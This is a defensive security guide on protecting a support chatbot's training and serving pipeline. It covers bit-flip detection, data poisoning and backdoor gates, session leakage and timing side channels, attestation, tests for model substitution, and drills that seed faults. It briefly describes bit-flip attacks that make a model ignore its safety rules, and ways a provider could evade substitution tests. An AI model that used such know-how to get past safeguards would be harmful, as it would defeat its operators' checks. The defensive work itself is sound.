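| Length of test text | Flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8.05% | 0.5% |
| 10 tokens | 68.4% | 0.5% |
| 40 tokens | 88.2% | 0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 97.1% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 tokens | 99.2% | 8.9% |

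With 200 tokens, LM-Fix detected 91.1% to 99.8% of single-bit flips across ten models and increased running time by 1.0% to 7.7%. The paper's text gives a detection rate of more than 98% at this length, but only one of the ten models in its table reached that. The missed flips were mostly in the least significant bits, and they did not meaningfully change the models' perplexity.

Tahmasivand and colleagues also tried two published attacks that use 5 to 25 flips to make a model ignore its safety rules. LM-Fix caught every variant on the one model they tested. Both attacks predate LM-Fix, so the result does not show how it would perform against flips chosen to leave the test output unchanged. After detecting a fault, LM-Fix can repair the damaged weights from a small store of spare data. The repair took less than a hundredth of the time needed to reload the model.

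In the strictest setting, the check runs after the model generates each reply and before the customer receives it. This is awkward for a chat service that displays words as the model produces them. The company could check every five minutes instead, but at 100 requests a minute, up to 500 customers might receive replies from a damaged model before the next check. Exact comparison also requires identical arithmetic, so each type of accelerator needs its own stored result. Because the company makes that result from the deployed model, the check would not detect a backdoor already in the weights.

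### Checking requests against the training data

To check customers' requests to the running model, the company can start with the schema it used for the training transcripts, but some rules have to change. A finished transcript contains at least one message from each side, whereas a new conversation has only the customer's first message. The server can refuse a request with a missing field, an unknown channel or more than 200 messages. It should also treat any special marker in the customer's text as ordinary characters, because a customer could otherwise type the marker that introduces the developer's instructions.

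The company's own programs can also cause the skew between training and serving described earlier. For example, the training program might keep the last 20 messages of a conversation while the server keeps only the last 10. The model would then often answer without the context it had learned to use, and no error would appear. To find such differences, the company can run 200 stored conversations through both programs and compare the resulting tokens, which should match except where the company intended a difference.

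Customers also change what they ask. The company can compare each week's requests with the training set, using the same distance between topic shares that it uses for new training batches. Suppose Spanish conversations made up 2% of the training set but now make up 15% of requests. If the model answers 95% of English questions correctly and 80% of Spanish ones, its overall accuracy has fallen from 94.7% to about 92.8%, even though its weights haven't changed. It is better to alert staff, send more of the Spanish conversations to human agents and add reviewed Spanish examples to the next training set than to refuse Spanish requests.

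For this comparison, the company can count topics and languages as requests arrive and store only the totals, rather than keeping every message. Storing less text also reduces what an intruder could steal.

### Keeping customers' conversations apart

A server that handles many customers has to check who owns each conversation as well as who is sending the request. The llama.cpp server can save the state of a conversation and restore it later if the operator turns on a certain option. Ibrahim and colleagues found that it required a valid access key but did not check whether the saved conversation belonged to the holder of that key.

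The researchers set up two clients with different keys. The first saved a conversation that contained a secret, and the second asked the server to restore it, which the server did in all 200 trials. When the second client then asked the model to continue the conversation, the model repeated the secret in 126 trials. Gemma and Qwen did so every time and Phi-4 only once in 50 trials, but this offers little protection because the second client had already obtained the first client's conversation state. The remedy is ordinary access control, in which the server stores the owner's identity with each saved conversation and compares it with the requester's identity before restoring anything.

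Customers can also learn about one another from response times. To save work, servers often store the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. With Qwen3.5-9B, the first word of a reply arrived after 47 milliseconds when the beginning was already stored and after 1,150 milliseconds when it was not. For each of the four models tested, response times perfectly separated 50 stored beginnings from 50 new ones, even over the internet. A customer could therefore guess how someone else's message began and test the guess.

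Random delays do little to hide whether the beginning of a conversation is already stored. In a simulation with typical variations of half a second, stored and new beginnings could still be told apart well by timing for all four models. The company would do better to keep a separate store for each customer and share only the developer's instructions, which begin every conversation. The support model would lose little speed, since two customers rarely open with the same long message.

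Prompts can also remain on a machine long after the reply. Ibrahim and colleagues put a unique code in each test prompt and searched for it afterwards:

- **In memory**, 13 or 14 copies of a prompt remained after the model had answered. After 12 clients had used the server in turn, the researchers could still recover text from 11 of them.
- **On disk**, the desktop program LM Studio had written prompts to a plain-text log, where they remained readable days later. Turning off one setting and restarting the program stopped this. The researchers found no such copies from Ollama.

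Modifying llama.cpp to clear some of the memory after use removed 69% of the leftover text, and clearing the model's stored working data changed response times by less than 0.6%. But text from 11 of 12 clients could still be recovered, the same number as before, because several parts of the program make their own copies. Running part of the model on an accelerator did not solve the problem either, because the main processor still prepares the prompt.

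An attacker would need to run a program under the same user account as the server to read this memory, so the company should run nothing else under that account. Restarting the server regularly would also help. After the researchers stopped the server, they found no prompts in the memory areas they examined, although they did not determine whether the physical memory had been overwritten. The study covers particular versions of programs that people mostly run on their own computers, and large commercial services may behave differently. A company that installs one of these programs on a shared server faces the same risks.

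### Hardware evidence about the serving machine

A customer, or a company renting someone else's machine, may want evidence about what runs there. Hardware attestation provides a statement signed by the machine's processor. It usually works in four steps:

1. As the machine starts, each program computes the digest *d* of the next one before running it. The hardware combines these digests in a protected register *r*, replacing its value with *H*(*r* ‖ *d*). Software can add to this record but cannot erase an entry.
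2. The verifier sends a new random number, which prevents the machine from reusing an old statement.
3. The processor signs the register and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. An accelerator can sign a similar statement about itself.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the digests with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it releases the key that decrypts the model or the transcripts.

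The verifier then knows that a genuine chip started the expected software. It does not know which weights the software loaded unless the software also adds their digest to the record. The statement should also include the public key for the customer's encrypted connection. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could show the customer a statement from one machine and answer requests from another.

Attestation leaves several problems open. The approved server program may have a flaw such as the missing ownership check in llama.cpp, and a matching digest does not show that a model is free of poisoning. A bit that flips after start-up does not alter the recorded digests, so attestation does not detect the change. The verifier also has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

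The slowdown from this protection depends on how much data moves between the main processor and the accelerator, because the hardware has to encrypt that data. If encryption cut the transfer rate from 40 to 4 gigabytes per second, loading the 14-gigabyte support model would take 3.5 seconds instead of 0.35, but a message of a few kilobytes would still cross almost instantly. A model too large for the accelerator's memory would slow down much more, because its weights have to be moved back and forth during each request. The company should time its own workload with the protection on and off before it decides.

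### Testing whether the promised model is answering

Customers cannot obtain attestation without the provider's help. They can compare replies on their own. Zhou and colleagues define the goal, which they call service integrity, with two conditions. For every input *x*, the replies *S*(*x*) from the service should be distributed almost like the replies *M*\*(*x*) from the promised model:

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

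Here *D* measures the distance between the two distributions and *ε* is the largest difference the customer will accept. The second condition is that the charge matches the published price for the tokens used. Zhou and colleagues examined seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers service integrity from the customer's side. The problem is worse with resellers, which may claim to pass requests to a well-known model without giving customers any way to confirm it.

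Suppose an electronics retailer pays to use the support model through the API and has no copy of the weights. During a trial period it sends a set of test questions many times and stores the replies. Later it sends the same questions with the same settings. Because the model's answers vary, the retailer has to compare whole collections of replies. If *a* and *a*′ are two old replies, *b* and *b*′ two new ones, and *k* a measure of how similar two replies are, it can compute

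*m* = average *k*(*a*, *a*′) + average *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 × average *k*(*a*, *b*)

If the same model wrote both collections, an old and a new reply should be about as similar as two old ones, and *m* should be close to zero. To check whether *m* is larger than chance would explain, the retailer can mix the old and new replies to each question, divide them at random into two groups and recompute *m*, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a value at least as large as the original *m*, chance is an unlikely explanation.

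The number of replies needed depends on how different the models are. Take a question that the promised model answers with "yes" in a share *p* of cases and a cheaper model in a share *q*. To detect the cheaper model 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, each collection needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*p* − *q*)²

| Promised model says "yes" | Service says "yes" | Replies needed in each collection |
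|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | About 20 |
| 60% | 50% | About 385 |
| 60% | 58% | About 9,500 |

Choosing questions on which the models disagree strongly therefore takes far less effort than sending more requests. A retailer that tested every day would also need a stricter threshold, because a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would raise the second row's figure from 385 to about 840.

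A provider could evade the test by using the cheaper model for only some requests. In the second row's example, if it did this for a quarter of requests, the service would answer "yes" 57.5% of the time and the retailer would need about 6,100 replies in each collection. A provider that recognised the test questions could also send them all to the promised model, so the retailer should change its questions regularly and word them like ordinary requests.

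A failed test does not prove fraud, because the company might have quantised the model, changed its instructions or released version 14, any of which could shift the replies. The retailer should first ask what changed, and its contract could require the company to announce new versions in advance. The test would also miss a cheaper model that the company was already using during the trial period, since the old and new replies would match. A reference from another source, such as the model developer's own service, is therefore better when one exists. Comparing replies also cannot confirm the bill if the service charges for reasoning it does not show.

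## Measuring whether the gates work

If the support company's gates have stopped nothing all year, either nobody attacked the pipeline or the gates missed the attacks. The logs look the same in both cases. To test the gates, the company can seed faults by deliberately sending harmless errors through the pipeline and recording which gate stops each one.

### A seeded fault for every boundary

The nightly permission tests show who can write where. Seeded faults test what happens when something bad arrives by a permitted route.

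| Boundary | Seeded fault | Gate that should stop it | Record it should leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped pages → data store | 20 pages with false reset instructions for an invented device | Content inspection | Addresses, matching rule, "dropped" |
| Contractor's transcripts → data store | A correctly signed batch with ratings of 9 on a five-point scale | Schema check | Batch digest, broken rule, "quarantined" |
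| Downloaded model → approved store | A pickle file that creates an empty file when opened | Format check | File digest, format, "rejected" |
| Outside libraries → training machines | A listed package with one byte changed | Digest check | Both digests, "installation stopped" |
| Company → rented machines | Evidence from a machine running unapproved software | Attestation check | Software digest, "nothing sent" |
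| Approved files → training run | A configuration file edited after inspection | Digest check before the run | File name, both digests, "not started" |
| Test questions → evaluation | A test set without its ten hardest questions | Digest check | Both digests, "report discarded" |
| Checkpoint → registry | An evaluation report signed by a researcher | Signer check | Key identifier, "held" |
| Registry → serving machines | Version 11, with its genuine signature | Version check | Both version numbers, an alert, "kept version 13" |
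| Customers → model | One test account's request for another's address | Account-lookup permissions | Both account numbers, "refused" |
| Logs → training data | 50 marked conversations from one test account | Per-account limit | Account number, how many it held |

The record matters because a fault can be stopped for an unrelated reason. If the training run does not start because the disk is full, the test does not show whether the digest check works. The company should count a test as a success only when the expected gate recorded the expected reason.

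The test should also include a file in a format that the gate's scanner cannot read. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that one scanner on Hugging Face reported "No issue" for formats it did not support. None of the site's scanners supported Skops, a format that Hugging Face promotes as secure. The gate should hold such a file and record it as "not examined".

The company should run these tests in a copy of the pipeline that has no route to customers. It should keep a separate list of the digests of all seeded items, and search every real training set for them before a run. The gates must not read this list, because they could then catch the seeded items without doing their normal checks. Human inspectors should not know which items are tests.

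### Two error rates and a third outcome

A gate can wrongly admit a bad artefact or wrongly hold a good one, so the company needs two figures for each gate:

wrongly admitted = bad artefacts admitted ÷ bad artefacts tested

wrongly held = good artefacts held ÷ good artefacts tested

Sometimes a scanner reaches no decision, and the two rates then depend on what the gate does next. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested three scanners on artificial model files that they had built themselves, grouped into 70 malicious and 65 harmless families. ModelScan made no mistakes in the 67 cases it decided, which gives it a perfect score on the usual accuracy measures. But it did not complete its analysis of the other 68 families, 48 of which were malicious. Their counts imply these results for a gate:

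| Gate's rule | Malicious families admitted | Harmless families held |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan; admit if undecided | 48 of 70 | 0 of 65 |
| ModelScan; hold if undecided | 0 of 70 | 20 of 65 |
| ModelScan; ask ModelAudit if undecided | 0 of 70 | 20 of 65 |
| ModelAudit alone | 0 of 70 | 60 of 65 |

A scanner with a perfect score could therefore let through more than two-thirds of the malicious families if the gate approved files on which the scanner gave no verdict. Passing those files to ModelAudit worked no better than holding them, because ModelAudit also flagged all 20 of the harmless ones. The harmless files used custom serialisation, though, which a cautious company might want to refuse anyway.

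### What a clean record proves

Suppose a gate stops all *n* faults in a test. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Faults tested, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One test a month for a year therefore proves little. A single miss in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

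The formula requires independent trials. Sending the same altered file to a digest check 300 times counts as one trial. Lan and colleagues grouped their 170 files into 145 families so that renamed copies of a file did not count as new evidence. Similarly, the company would learn little about its content filter from 300 invented conversations written from one template.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate at which a gate wrongly holds artefacts. *DITTO* (2026) uses a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle models. A scanner that made no mistakes on a benchmark of this size could still miss up to 3.2% of malicious models and wrongly flag up to 0.3% of harmless ones. The tool that Digregorio and colleagues built flagged only 23 of almost 78,000 files, so it wrongly flagged at most 0.03% of them. That figure applies only to PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last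 updated in 2025.

A bound also applies only to faults like the ones tested. ModelAudit caught all 70 malicious families in Lan and colleagues' test, which puts the bound on its miss rate at 4.2%. But Ali and Case (2026) report in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that it detected only 93% of 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, and that ModelScan detected 29%. Both rates may be too high, because the 41 models are the ones Ali and Case's own tool found, and every tool may have missed others.

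### When almost every alarm is false

The scan of Hugging Face described earlier found five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories. If these were the only ones and a scanner wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would raise about 3,273 false alarms and catch at most five malicious models. At most one alarm in 656 would be real, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 546 hours.

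In general, let *π* be the share of items that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the scanner catches and *f* its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

When *π* is far smaller than *f*, most of a scanner's alarms are false, even if it catches everything. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1%, and only rare exceptions got as low as 0.1%.

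The result changes a lot with *π*, which depends on what people count as malicious. Ali and Case found their 41 models among 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face. At the same 0.1% false-alarm rate, a scanner that caught all 41 would also raise 105 false alarms, so 28% of its alarms would be real. Broader definitions produce far more flags. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in about 51,700 of more than four million models, or roughly 1.3%. Most of these are probably not attacks.

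Studies that reviewed their alarms by hand had equally varied results. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched the introductory pages of two million GitHub repositories for hidden text addressed to AI systems. A classifier flagged text in 1,864 repositories, but only four of those contained attacks. *MalTotal* (2026) flagged 1,553 of about 120,000 repositories for malicious code, and reviewers confirmed 564, or 36%.

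*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) recommends accepting extra false alarms and having analysts sort through them, because a stricter threshold may miss real attacks. This is good advice when there are few items to check. The support company might download 50 models a year, so even a scanner that wrongly flagged 40% would create only 20 reviews. A site the size of Hugging Face needs a second automatic test before a person reviews the flagged models.

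The second test has to make different mistakes from the first. ModelAudit and Fickling both wrongly flagged the same 50 harmless families in Lan and colleagues' test, so requiring them to agree would remove only ten of ModelAudit's 60 false alarms. Ali and Case's tool instead runs each model and records which model operation caused each request to the operating system. It raised no false alarms on an independent dataset, and the median scan took 12.3 seconds. At that speed, checking 3,278 alarms would take about 11 hours of computer time, although some scans take much longer. The tool misses code that does not run during the test, so the company should still convert a cleared file to a safe format.

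Quarantine also needs a rule for items that nobody has time to review. The company should delete them after a set period, because releasing them automatically would let an attacker get through by flooding the queue. It should also occasionally add a marked bad item to the queue. A reviewer who handles 20 alarms a day, of which one in 656 is real, would see a real one about once every 33 working days and might stop looking carefully. The added items keep reviewers alert and let the company measure how often they approve something they should have stopped.

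### Removing one gate at a time

The seeded faults show whether the expected gate works. To find out what would happen if it failed, the company can switch off the gates one at a time in the test copy and resend all the faults each time. With 11 gates and 11 faults, this takes 121 trials. If a fault gets all the way through only when one gate is off, that gate is a single point of failure for that fault.

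With the format check off, for example, the seeded pickle file would reach the isolated machine, where monitoring should detect the file that the pickle creates. With the version check off, version 11 would load normally unless the serving configuration specified the exact digest of the current version.

Gates that look independent may rely on the same component. If every digest check reads one list of approved digests, switching off any single check may reveal no weakness, but an attacker who edits the list defeats them all. The company should also remove each shared component in turn, including the digest list, the store of trusted keys and the system that sends alerts.

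These tests can also reveal a check that adds nothing. In Lan and colleagues' results, a gate that rejected any file flagged by any of the three scanners would catch all 70 malicious families. Removing Fickling would change nothing. Removing ModelAudit would also leave all 70 caught, and would cut wrongly flagged families from 60 to 50. One artificial test doesn't justify dropping a scanner, but a company could reasonably ask what the scanner contributes.

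### Defences that weaken one another

A digest check only reads a file, so adding one cannot make the model worse. Other defences change the data or the model, and one may undo another's effect. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a system to measure these interactions. They surveyed 35 published defences, 11 of which had no public code, and got 11 of the 35 working together. They tested more than 700 combinations on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10.

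For each defence, the system compares the same combination with and without it, then looks for the smallest combination in which the difference appears. Sharma and colleagues treated changes below 2% as negligible and changes above 5% as severe.

Of 15 pairs that they compared with earlier research, eight conflicted. The stage at which a defence acts made a large difference:

| First defence | Second defence | Result |
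|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (training on deliberately distorted images) | Pruning neurons after training to remove backdoors | Conflict |
| Adversarial training | Removing outliers before training | Both defences improved by more than 5% |
| Watermark added to the training data | Pruning neurons after training | Conflict |
| Watermark added to the training data | Removing outliers before training | Neither changed |

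A watermark lets a model's owner recognise a stolen copy. The watermark in this test was itself a trigger planted in 10% of the training images, so it is not surprising that a tool for removing backdoors damaged it.

The order of the defences also mattered. Removing outliers before adding the watermark gave better results than the reverse, but only when another defence followed during or after training, so testing these two steps alone would not have revealed the difference.

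When a combination included a defence applied before or during training, interference appeared more than 95% of the time. Sharma and colleagues count improvements as interference, so this figure overstates the harm. Some of the smaller effects may also be noise, because the researchers count interference from 2% but accept differences of up to 3% as normal variation when reproducing a published result.

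Percentages from a small image classifier do not transfer to a language model, but the company should expect similar unexpected conflicts between its defences. For example, if one program deletes phone numbers before another searches for repeated strings, the search cannot find an attacker's phone number in 200 planted conversations. Predicting which pairs of defences will conflict is also unreliable. Sharma and colleagues note that other researchers' earlier method predicted no conflict between adversarial training and backdoor removal, but those researchers then found one in their own experiments. The company should rerun all its seeded faults whenever it adds, removes or reorders a defence that changes the data or the model.

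### Rehearsing recovery

Some faults will get past every gate, so the company should practise dealing with one. Twice a year, an organiser can choose a conversation in dataset version 8 and announce that it is poisoned. The staff then have three tasks:

1. **Trace** the conversation to every dataset version that contains it, every model trained on those versions, and every adapter, quantised copy or later model built from them. They should also find the logged replies that those models wrote.
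2. **Roll back** the serving machines to the newest approved version that is not on the list.
3. **Retrain** from a clean base model without the conversation or the logged replies, and run all the release tests on the result.

The organiser prepares the correct list beforehand, so the exercise measures how much the staff missed as well as how long they took.

Tracing is much harder once a model has left the company. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* followed 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, many for unsafe formats rather than proven attacks. The researchers found 419 fine-tuned versions, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 deployed applications that used them. One sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads had 24 fine-tuned versions and appeared in 449 code repositories. The researchers identified fine-tuned versions by tags that name a model's base,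 so they would have missed any version without a tag. The support company can replace the model behind its own API, but it cannot recall weights it has given to customers.

The company should keep these figures from its tests and exercises:

| Figure | Measured from | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | A gate admits the fault | The first alert |
| Time to trace | The first alert | Staff have listed everything affected |
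| Time to rollback | The decision to roll back | The last serving machine has changed version |
| Time to retrain | The decision to retrain | A replacement passes the release gate |

Alongside these times, it should record the share of affected artefacts that staff found, the age of the oldest item in quarantine and both error rates for each gate. The random reruns of old tests provide another measure, the number of outdated results they uncover.

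A team can use its detection, tracing and rollback times to find where improvement would help most. Suppose the service answers 100 requests a minute, detection takes two days, and tracing and rollback together take half an hour. Customers would receive about 291,000 replies from the bad model. Halving the detection time would prevent 144,000 of them, compared with 1,500 for halving the tracing and rollback time.

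Faults that nobody detects have no detection time, so the average excludes them and makes the gates look more effective than they are. If the company seeds ten faults, finds six within a day and never finds the other four, it should report that it detected six of ten within a day, not that detection takes less than a day.
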